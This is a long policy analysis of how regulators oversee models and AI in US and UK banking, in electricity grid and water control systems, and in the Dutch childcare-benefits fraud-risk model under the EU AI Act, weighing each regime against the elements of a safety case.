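Unlike a robotaxi company in California, an American bank needs no permit before it uses a new lending model. Regulators expect the bank to check its own models, a practice called model risk management. The bank lists its quantitative models, assigns people who did not build them to look for faults, and monitors the models' performance. Few sectors outside engineering have a practice this thorough. In April 2026, the regulators rewrote their guidance on model risk management and excluded generative AI from it.

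The guidance they replaced, SR 11-7, dated from 2011. The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks trusted models that underestimated how many investments could fail together, and too few people inside the banks challenged those models.

### From the inventory to the boardroom

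A hypothetical bank has a model that estimates how likely each car loan applicant is to stop paying. The bank first enters the model in an inventory, with details such as its purpose, owner and known limitations.

The bank then rates the model's importance, or "materiality," which under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) depends on the model's purpose and on how much business relies on its output. A model used for $2 billion of loans would get close attention. One that predicts how much cash a branch will need might only be listed in the inventory and checked occasionally to make sure nobody has started using it for something more important.

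Validation comes next, normally before the model is first used. Validators need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to force a change. Regulators call this kind of review "effective challenge". For the car-loan model, validators might ask whether data from years of low unemployment can predict defaults in a recession.

They also compare predictions with results. Suppose the model predicted that 400 of 10,000 borrowers would default, and 600 did. If borrowers default independently, chance would typically move the count by only about 20 (√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96)), so it can't explain the extra 200 defaults. A recession could explain them, because it pushes many borrowers into default together. The validators have to work out whether a recession or a flaw in the model caused the extra defaults before they decide whether to recalibrate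 the model, restrict its use or ask for a new one.

After launch, the bank keeps making this comparison and watches for changes in its customers, products and markets. Internal auditors check that the whole process works, without repeating the validation. The 2011 guidance also called for senior managers to report regularly to the board on significant model risk, but the 2026 guidance doesn't mention boards of directors.

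A model that a bank buys is harder to validate than one it builds, because the supplier may keep the code and training data secret. Regulators still expect the bank to learn how the model works, validate it and monitor its performance.

### Validation compared with the five elements

| Element | What a bank has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed for a stated use | A statement of purpose and known limitations | Ways the model could harm customers or markets |
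| Written argument | Documents on design and testing, and the validators' findings | An argument that the remaining harm is acceptable |
| Independent assessment | Validators who can demand changes | Independence from the bank that employs them |
| Approval point | Validation, normally before first use | Approval by someone outside the bank |
| Monitoring that updates the argument | Regular comparison of predictions with results | An argument to update |

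Regulators define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples include financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed management decisions. A bank has good reason to look for mistakes that lose it money, but it is less likely to find those that harm its customers. If the car-loan model approves a bad borrower, the bank finds out when the payments stop, but if it rejects someone who would have repaid, the bank never finds out because there was no loan. The model can therefore look accurate while it rejects thousands of reliable borrowers.

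A safety case for the same model would list wrongful refusal as a hazard, and the bank would need evidence of how often it happens. The bank could get this evidence by lending to a small random sample of the applicants the model rejected. This would cost money, so a bank would presumably not do it unless required to.

Consumer law covers part of the gap. American lenders must not discriminate and must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and the European Union lists credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. But a bank can meet these duties through its compliance department without ever combining that department's work with the validators' work in a single argument.

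Regulators must already approve the internal models that some large banks use to calculate how much capital to hold against losses. This approval protects the banks' solvency and benefits a car-loan applicant only indirectly.

### Guidance that leaves out generative AI

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to combat money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook for examiners on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

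The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also suit a smaller bank with unusually many or complex models. The guidance is not binding, and a bank that departs from it will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone. Regulators can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law that result from poor model management. An examiner who finds an important unvalidated model must therefore show that using it is unsafe or unlawful.

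Banks may follow the guidance anyway. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule despite its label, according to the American Banker column. But examiners' powers are also in dispute. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

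A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision). The regulators explain only that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to choose controls through its general risk management.

There is a good reason to exclude generative AI. Validators can compare the car-loan model's predictions with what happened, but a chatbot that explains loan terms produces sentences rather than predictions. It may also answer the same question differently tomorrow, and it may run on a model that an outside supplier keeps changing. Validating it under SR 11-7 could have produced a lot of paperwork and little confidence in the chatbot. The American Banker column accepts this and objects only that the regulators removed one framework without supplying another.

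That objection is strong. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suspected that structured arguments help most where both the task and the technology are new. If they were right, the regulators excluded the systems that would benefit most from such arguments.

In April the OCC announced that the regulators would issue a public request for information "in the near future", covering model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned on 12 June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and it does not seem to have appeared by the end of November. The FDIC has published a separate request about its IT examinations. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC wants to know, among other things, how examiners can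 tell unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments.

Examiners were already asking banks about their use of AI in lending and sanctions screening, and whether they had "kill switches", according to CNA's unnamed sources. By October the questions also covered Chinese-developed models and ways to shut down autonomous agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Banks had to answer before anyone had published detailed criteria, as did the first landlords called in by England's Building Safety Regulator.

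### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, described in its announcement *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers ordinary chatbots; federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence (Legal 500, *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk*, 2026).

The OCC's framework is closer to a safety case than SR 26-2 is. It begins with a written purpose for each system, which the bank may state in testable terms. For example, a bank might allow its chatbot to explain a fee but not to waive one. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the bank may treat any action outside the approved purpose as a failure, even if the action looks reasonable. If the chatbot waived a fee for a customer who deserved it, the bank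 would still need to find out how the chatbot became able to waive fees.

Harm to customers also gets much more attention. The OCC warns about chatbots that invent fees, interest rates or bank policies. After such a mistake, the bank may identify everyone affected, assess each person's loss and have someone independent verify the remedy. The framework also has four illustrative risk tiers based largely on consequences. Real-time credit decisions are in the top tier, and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second.

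The framework also covers human review, the control NHS surgeries rely on for AI-written notes. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that reviewers need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject what the system produces. For example, an employee who approves 400 letters an hour lacks that capacity, even with the authority to reject them.

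Banks do not have to follow the OCC's framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that it creates no enforceable standards, and the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The approvals it describes happen inside the bank. The framework has 16 components, from privacy to cybersecurity, and a bank could document each one well without ever explaining why together they make its chatbot safe enough. Medical device makers can have the same problem with the many standards they follow.

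One of the framework's better ideas is to judge a system by the damage it could do rather than by its sophistication. OCC (2026) points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American stock trading firm Knight Capital lost a lot of money on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in installing software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found that a technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market, and that nobody had checked. The eighth server still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a signal that switched it on. The old function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so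 it kept trading.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's systems turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm lost over $460 million and needed an emergency rescue by investors. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

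Model validation would probably not have helped, even if Knight had been a bank. The regulators' definition of a model excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so the order router would not have been in the bank's model inventory. A hazard log starts from the harm, here "the system sends orders that no customer placed", and applies to any kind of software.

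An automatic cut-off, like the one on the bath, could have kept the loss small even though nobody knew about the eighth server. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that would stop the trading.

The SEC already had a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of automated orders, and in October 2013 Knight became the first firm it penalised under that rule. Knight paid $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and some other trading systems to test their technology and report failures, but the regulation left out most brokers. European rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once and to write a validation report every year.

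Limits like these suit trading because the danger can be measured. A position limit would not catch a chatbot that gives 30,000 customers the wrong repayment date. The OCC's framework recognises that an AI system can do harm while running normally in technical terms, and it suggests rate limits, restricted permissions and ways to suspend an agent. A bank could release each new version of the chatbot to 500 customers and read a sample of its answers before releasing it to the rest.

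### Ten banks with one supplier

Knight's rivals did not run its software, so its error did not spread to their systems. But many banks may soon buy AI from the same few suppliers. Suppose ten banks use AI to detect fraud, and each bank's model has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. The table compares ten unrelated models with one shared model, assuming that the shared model fails at all ten banks at once.

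| Chance in a given year | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank's model fails | 1% | 1% |
| At least one bank's model fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| At least five banks' models fail | about 1 in 41 million | 1% |

A bank's own validators can estimate only the first row, so ten careful validations would give the same answer in both cases. The last row matters most to the financial system. If one bank starts blocking genuine payments, its customers may have accounts elsewhere and shops can keep trading, but if half the banks do it on the same morning, many people can't buy food. Real cases fall between the two columns because banks adapt a supplier's model to their own data and customers.

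Individual customers also lose the safeguard of being able to apply elsewhere. Suppose every lender wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. A good applicant who tries four lenders whose models err independently has a 1 in 160,000 chance of being rejected by all four. If the lenders share a model that gives each of them the same answer about that applicant, the chance is 1 in 20. In both cases each lender has a 5% error rate, which it could defend to a validator.

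SR 26-2 asks banks to consider the combined risk from models with common data, assumptions or methods, but each bank can do this only for its own models. It usually doesn't know what its competitors have bought, so assessing the combined risk across banks falls to regulators or suppliers. Customers' own software could create a similar problem. FedScoop reports that Senator Ruben Gallego has warned that AI agents searching for risk could set off a bank run.

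American regulators are rewriting their guidance on suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that the draft, which is also non-binding, discusses consortia. Ten banks assessing a supplier together could probably demand more information than any of them alone. But if the joint assessors miss a fault, all ten banks miss it, so regulators should still test the supplier's most widely used models separately. Comments were due by 16 November, but the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced more time.

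### Britain's case for principles

The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee has pushed for action on shared failures. In a report on AI in financial services, published on 20 January 2026 and summarised by the law firm Linklaters (2026), it argues that the regulators' wait-and-see approach exposes consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee wants the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, to run AI-specific stress tests. It also wants the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud suppliers as "critical third parties" before the end of 2026, which would bring them under the financial regulators' supervision.

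In an ordinary stress test, banks calculate how they would cope with the same hypothetical recession. An AI version might have every bank assume that its main supplier's model fails at noon, or that all their trading systems sell in response to the same false news report. Regulators could then add up the banks' responses to see the combined effect, which no single validation can show. Supervisors already share some of the committee's concern. According to the Khaleej Times report, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because AI could disrupt markets sooner than the supervisors had feared.

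The committee's third recommendation is that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection and individual accountability rules apply to AI. The FCA argues that its existing rules are flexible enough. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, so a bank whose chatbot misleads people about fees can't excuse itself by blaming the technology. In January 2026 the FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executives, to lead a review of AI's longer-term effects on retail finance.

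Critics sometimes underrate the case for principles over detailed rules. Detailed AI rules written in 2023 would have barely covered agents. Banks also tend to turn guidance into rules, as the British industry warns. The Paypers reports that American regulators found banks treating the regulators' 2023 guidance on suppliers as prescriptive, with some applying heavy oversight to every supplier regardless of risk. Staff who are investigating a furniture supplier have less time to check the fraud model.

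The FCA can also help firms by publishing what it finds inside them, as it did in September 2026 when it reported on how firms use advanced AI to look for weaknesses in their own computer systems. According to Mondaq, the firms' choice of model mattered less than their controls and human oversight, and without good validation the AI produced long lists of plausible problems that staff could not prioritise. The FCA also found that AI can combine several minor weaknesses into a serious route of attack, so ranking each weakness separately is no longer enough. Ranking weaknesses separately is also not enough for banks' models.

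A goal-setting regime like the nuclear industry's sets a goal and requires operators to prove they have met it. British and American banks have goals, such as "deliver good outcomes", but no general duty to prove that each AI system meets them. Regulators could add that duty without writing detailed rules by asking for a short written argument for each system in the top risk tier, such as one that decides on loans in real time. Banks would find this easier than most organisations because they already employ people to challenge models.

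## Power and water control systems: security guidance in place of a safety case

Regulators can fine a North American grid operator for breaking reliability standards, whereas the US guidance on banks' models is not binding. But the grid standards mostly cover reliable operation and computer security, and none seems to require a utility to argue that an AI tool is safe for the job the tool does.

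Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. Unlike an error in a bank's model, which usually costs money, an OT error can black out a city or leave bacteria in its drinking water.

### Forecasts, advice and direct control

The most established uses of AI on the grid are forecasting and maintenance. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study, describes tools that predict demand, wind and sunshine, and others that look for signs of failure in transformers. Entergy Louisiana uses smart meter data to find transformers that are close to failing. Its system has reportedly prevented 536 outages, partly by rerouting power automatically, but that figure depends on an estimate of which transformers would have failed.

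Other tools advise people in control rooms. In September 2025 CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, was piloting an assistant called Genie. CAISO's staff read large numbers of outage reports, often under time pressure. Genie picks out the important words in these reports, matches them with maps, weather and grid data, and summarises the result in plain language. It doesn't operate any equipment, but if its summary left out a power line due for repair, an operator might approve work on a second line that the grid needs while the first is out.

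Such tools seem to be at an early stage elsewhere. ISON (2024), a network of grid operators, described work on automated decision support as research scoping. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning "can assist" staff with real-time recommendations, which does not mean that it already does.

Direct control is rarer, and utilities approach it cautiously. In wildfire prevention, for example, a model that detects a line sparking in dry weather can trigger a power cut. Water companies can use AI in the same three ways, to forecast demand, to advise on chemical doses and to run pumps.

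Stewart and colleagues rank several uses of AI by the harm that would result if it went wrong, considering injuries, the size and length of outages, equipment damage and cost. They also rank the harm from not using AI.

| Use | If the AI goes wrong | If the utility does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance needs | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults on the network | Moderate to high | High |
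| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

Autonomous control has the worst balance of risk and benefit in these rankings, because it can do the most harm and a utility loses only a moderate amount by waiting. The rankings are judgements, and the same use could rank higher at another utility. They also start from a list of ten kinds of attack on machine learning, such as false sensor readings or tampered training data. Some of the examples are honest mistakes, such as maintenance staff overruling a tool so often that they can teach it to ignore unusual readings. A hazard log, however, would cover every cause of an outage, including those that involve no attacker.

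### Binding standards for the grid

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. Nobody in the control room realised the software had failed for more than an hour, while the company's power lines were failing. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made reliability standards mandatory.

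The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the power grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Auditors check compliance, and fines can exceed $1 million a day. Grid operators must keep lines within their limits, employ certified control-room staff and protect important computers. A standard that took effect in 2018 also required control rooms to have a monitor that alerts staff if the alarm software fails. This safeguard works whether or not the alarm software contains AI.

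Standards like these give a company a reason to choose its tools carefully, because overloading a line breaks the rules whichever tool recommended it. But the penalty comes only after the overload. A poor tool could give bad advice for years before that advice coincided with a heatwave and a broken transformer, and auditors would have no grounds to object in the meantime.

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024, but it is not binding. Nearly a year later, Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and no standard way to test whether an AI tool is safe for the grid. Later work does not seem to have provided either. In March 2026, FERC approved 11 revised cybersecurity standards, which allow companies to run several virtual computers on one machine (FERC, 2026). *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026), a presentation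 from the grid operator PJM, covers a NERC project on large computing sites, but it treats them as electricity customers and does not deal with AI in the control room.

American water companies have lighter duties. Under a 2018 law, those serving more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their systems, including automated ones, every five years. They certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so, but they don't have to submit the assessment.

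### The guidance of December 2025

The fullest guidance on AI in control systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre wrote it with seven other agencies and published it on 3 December 2025. The guidance is voluntary. All nine agencies work on security, intelligence or law enforcement, and none regulates the safety of power stations or waterworks.

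The guidance has four principles. Utilities should understand AI, including how models lose accuracy when conditions change and how staff lose skills they no longer practise. They should consider whether a plant needs AI at all, since an established tool may do the job. They should set up governance and assurance, including testing away from the live plant. They should also build in oversight and failsafes so that staff can return to ordinary automation or manual control.

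The agencies give their firmest warning about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can invent plausible answers. This is sound advice, but it isn't clear what counts as making a decision. A language model that only summarises outage reports doesn't make the decision, but the person who approves the outage may have read only the summary.

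The agencies also want utilities to demand that suppliers disclose their AI features, identify where the models run and let the utility switch features off. A supplier should also warn customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This last demand is the closest to safety reporting, because it applies even when nobody has attacked the system.

| Part of the guidance | Element it supports | What is still missing |
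|---|---|---|
| Understand AI | Hazards, through a general list of AI risks | The hazards of this tool in this plant |
| Consider AI use in OT | Hazards, through a stated use with requirements | An argument that meeting the requirements is enough |
| Governance and assurance | Assessment, through tests and audits | An assessor with no stake in the approval |
| Oversight and failsafes | Monitoring, through logs and safety limits | A written justification that monitoring could test |
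| Warning on language models | Approval, as advice to refuse one use | Anyone with power to enforce the refusal |
| Demands on suppliers | Hazards and monitoring, through disclosure | A duty on suppliers to agree |

The agencies' worked example shows why the written argument matters. An invented organisation wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The assessment lists one risk, that the organisation could replace equipment too early. It omits the more dangerous error, a failing generator that the AI classifies as healthy. The requirements include "reliable predictive failure detection" but give no number for it, although the assessment sets numerical targets for network use, downtime and maintenance costs. Elsewhere CISA tells utilities to understand how often a system misses real problems, so the agencies know about this hazard. If they had needed to argue that the generator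 tool was safe, they would probably have noticed the omission.

### A secure system that gives bad advice

In the guidance, "safety" means physical safety and "security" means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The two overlap, since an attacker who changes a sensor reading can cause a physical accident, but evidence of one can be useless for showing the other.

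Suppose a waterworks has a model that recommends how much chlorine to add. The supplier trained it on data from river water, where cloudy water generally needs more chlorine. During a drought the town switches to a borehole. The new water is very clear but contains ammonia, which uses up chlorine. The model recommends a low dose because the water is clear, the operator accepts it, and too little chlorine remains to kill bacteria in the pipes.

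Nobody has attacked this system. The company encrypted the data, controlled access, and kept a complete and accurate log, including of the harmful recommendations. A security audit would produce the same good results whether the recommended dose was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio for the claim "the dose is safe" is 1. Relevant evidence would include tests on borehole water, a rule that staff stop using the model when the water source changes, and readings of the chlorine left after treatment.

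Readings from an ordinary chlorine sensor downstream could also serve as a guard, triggering an alarm whenever the level fell too low. CISA recommends checking AI output against alternative sensors and setting limits for safe operation. A utility that followed all of CISA's advice might well avoid the accident. But a utility could also complete only the cybersecurity work, which is more familiar and easier to audit, and believe it had finished.

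Some security measures do support a safety argument. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way back in. This closes a route for attackers and also prevents the AI from moving a valve. The utility can then make a much simpler argument about direct control and concentrate on what happens when people act on the AI's advice.

### Whether an operator in charge is enough

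Leaving the final decision to a trained operator protects against bad advice only if the operator notices it, and there is evidence that people often don't. The agencies rely heavily on this safeguard, and many utilities would also argue that bad advice does no harm until a person accepts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out, while those without it missed about 3%, although both groups could see the same instruments. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

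The staff in FirstEnergy's control room were professionals, who may be more careful than students in a simulator, and they were used to software that alerted them when something was wrong. While their alarms were silent, other companies telephoned them about problems on the network, but for more than an hour the staff did not work out what had happened.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose five of a utility's 1,000 transformers will fail this month, and a tool flags 90% of the failing ones and 2% of the healthy ones. It will produce about 24 alarms, only four or five of them real. Staff who have inspected a dozen healthy transformers may reasonably start to put off the next inspection. For much the same reason, CISA tells utilities to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, and warns that alarm errors distract operators.

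A utility can measure how well its staff supervise an AI tool. Control rooms already train people on simulators, so a trainer could insert wrong recommendations and count how many the staff miss. By the formula for clean trials, staff would have to catch all 29 of 29 wrong recommendations to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. The errors should be rare and unannounced, because people who expect a trick in every session will be unusually alert.

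The results will probably depend on whether the operator has independent information and enough time to use it. At the waterworks, an operator who sees the model's recommended dose but no chlorine reading has nothing to check it against. According to Stewart and colleagues, NERC has warned that people often assume an AI system reasons as they do. An operator who assumes this might think the model had taken the borehole into account. Watching one's own tool carefully would also not prevent operators from making decisions that don't fit together. Stewart and colleagues cite a RAND study which found that this may happen when some grid operators have AI assistance and others don't.

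People can't supervise the fastest decisions. Equipment that isolates a fault acts in a fraction of a second, so a person can only review what it did. The grid does have an advantage over most uses of AI, because engineers know which physical limits to check. Voltage should normally stay within about 5% of its intended value, and in a 60-hertz system a drop of 0.2 hertz is a major event. Stewart and colleagues describe designs in which an AI system proposes an action and a simpler program checks it against the physics before it takes effect.

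They add that utilities could relax such checks as trust in the AI grows. That would be a mistake, because years without an accident can hide a hazard, as they did with the Nimrod. They also give an example of a standard for moving from advice to automatic action, which is 99% correct recommendations in a trial. This standard is weak, because at 300 actions a day it would allow three mistakes a day, and a trial of a few months might not include a bad storm.

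Physical limits do not settle every decision. If a model cuts power to a valley because it wrongly detects a fire risk, a resident's breathing machine may stop even though every voltage is normal. If it misses a real risk, people may die in a fire. Stewart and colleagues would prioritize avoiding fires and deaths over keeping the power on, which is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and write down why.

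### Old equipment, small utilities and undisclosed AI

Control systems often contain equipment much older than the AI a utility wants to add. Old devices may lack standard data formats, and CISA warns that AI may not respond quickly enough for some control tasks. Stewart and colleagues point out that a zero in some records means that a sensor was offline. A model trained on those records could treat a transformer as cool when its thermometer had failed.

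Failures are often too rare for a utility to test a tool properly. A utility might have only a dozen transformer failures on record. Even if a tool detected all 12, without having seen any of them in training, its miss rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Simulated failures would help, but they can omit unusual cases that nobody anticipated. Several utilities could pool their records if they showed that their transformers were similar enough.

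Small utilities will find all this harder. They often buy finished products, can't afford to try several, and lack the bargaining power to have one changed. According to Stewart and colleagues, many have also adopted cloud computing faster than large utilities, partly because regulators watch them less closely, and the same will probably happen with AI. The utilities with the fewest engineers would then be installing AI with the least oversight. CISA's demands on suppliers help small utilities least, because suppliers can more easily ignore a town of 4,000 people than a large customer.

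Some control devices now come with AI built in. If the supplier doesn't mention it, the utility can't include it in a hazard log, train staff to question it, or retest it after an update. If a pump controller's new software learns from past demand and adjusts the pressure by itself, engineers may spend weeks looking for a leak that doesn't exist. CISA wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose such features, but most equipment already in use was bought under older contracts. A utility could begin by asking every existing supplier, in writing, whether its products contain any component that learns from data, and what happens when someone switches that component off.

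NERC's auditors could ask the larger companies for the answers and for a short safety argument for any tool that advises the control room or acts by itself. Smaller companies could share the work. Dairyland Power Cooperative already offers VoltWrite, its private generative AI platform, to other rural electricity cooperatives. A cooperative that shares software this way could also supply the part of the safety argument that is common to all its users.

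## Welfare decisions: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the EU AI Act

Engineers can check an AI tool on the power grid against known limits on voltage and frequency, but a welfare office has no such limits for software that helps decide whom to suspect of fraud. A mistake there harms a family's income, rights and home life. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model on parents who claimed childcare benefit, and several official inquiries have examined what went wrong. That model would probably count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, but the Act's main duties for such systems do not apply until December 2027.

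### How the model chose applications

About 583,000 Dutch households received childcare benefit at the time of the data protection authority's inquiry. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits department, pays parents in advance and checks later, so a mistake on a form can leave them with a large debt. The department focused increasingly on fraud from 2011, and even more so after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

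The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Toeslagen had used the model since 2013 and trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Each month, staff manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. Toeslagen described a slightly different rule to the national ombudsman, under which staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that.

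The employee reviewed what the parent had entered, or contacted the parent, but could not see which indicators had produced the score. Meanwhile, Toeslagen could withhold the payment and ask for documents. If these were in order, it paid the benefit with any arrears. Toeslagen's director gave the sensible explanation that the aim was to catch mistakes early, before parents had to repay large sums.

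One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Being foreign raised the score, but not enough to make it high without other indicators. A second nationality did not affect this indicator, because the model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. The tax authority said the model had used the indicator since 2013, but the AP could confirm this only from March 2016 onward, because nobody had documented the earlier training.

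AP ruled the nationality indicator unnecessary and discriminatory. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, yet the model had no indicator for lawful residence. Toeslagen dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018, but only because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications.

### Harsh rules and official conduct

The model could delay a payment, but the rules could leave parents with ruinous debts over small mistakes. For years Toeslagen reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, and the highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. A hypothetical mother who received €15,000 and could not prove she had paid €400 of her share would have owed all of it back.

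Officials made this worse. AP cites the national ombudsman, who in 2017 found Toeslagen's approach disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee, which concluded that Toeslagen had deliberately overstepped the limits of enforcement. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childcare organisations, and in two cases staff requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality. An order form from July 2013 also contains a request for the nationality of all applicants every month. The employee involved later deleted the queries, citing privacy rules, so AP could not establish what anyone had done with the results.

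After a complaint in 2017, the tax authority told AP that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, Toeslagen's director admitted that this was wrong or incomplete. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), the system still held the dual nationality of more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, although the tax office should have removed it in 2014. A press article in the files of the Maryland General Assembly reports that a Dutch parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it.

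Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the compensation scheme has since recognised roughly 40,000. These figures cover the whole scandal, and there seems to be no separate count for the model. At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent staff about 9,000 applications between January 2013 and July 2020, and some of those will have contained real mistakes. Unless the 0.8 rule added many more, most of the wronged families' cases did not start with the model.

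Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal in 2019. The Dutch Ministry of Finance told parliament that the model had not been used since July 2020, the month AP published its report. The ministry accepted the report's conclusions and repeated this in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). The government resigned in January 2021.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) fined the tax office €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021). It later fined the office another €3.7 million over a separate system, a blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). Both fines were paid with taxpayers' money. Independent scrutiny of the model began only after it had been in use for years.

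### The same model under the AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (Smuha, 2025) distinguishes high-risk AI in products from stand-alone systems that mainly threaten people's rights. The Act lists the stand-alone uses, which include credit scoring, hiring and decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim essential benefits. It includes benefits decisions because claimants usually depend on the benefits and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority (EU AI Act, *Recital 58*).

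The tax authority's model would almost certainly count as high-risk under the Act, even if it was used only to select applications for checks and not to decide them. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and scoring parents on dozens of details about them is almost certainly profiling.

The Act divides duties between the deployer and the provider, which develops the system. An authority that builds its own model is both.

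| Duty | Who has it | What it would mean for the childcare model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | List foreseeable harms to health, safety and rights, such as withholding money from a parent entitled to it, and reduce them |
| Technical file | Provider | Record the design, indicators, training data, tests and known limits |
| Human oversight | Both | Design the model so that staff can interpret and overrule a score, and assign trained people to do it |
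| Fundamental rights assessment | Deployer | Before first use, describe who could be harmed, how, and how they can complain |
| Registration | Both | Enter the system and its use in an EU database |
| Incident reports | Mainly the provider | Report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |

The technical file might have helped most, because a list of indicators in it would have made it much harder to tell AP in 2017 that nationality played no part in selecting people. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain such files, though under the 2026 amendments they must normally request them through the authority that supervises AI products.

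The human oversight duty would also have required a change, because an employee who cannot see why an application scored 0.9 has little basis for disagreeing with the score. The Act specifically mentions people's tendency to trust automated output too much, which the students in the flight simulator also showed.

Incident reporting would probably have helped less, because the tax authority would have had to notice the discrimination and accept that it was unlawful before reporting it. A delayed payment looks the same whether the cause was nationality or a missing signature, so only statistics on groups of parents would have revealed the discrimination.

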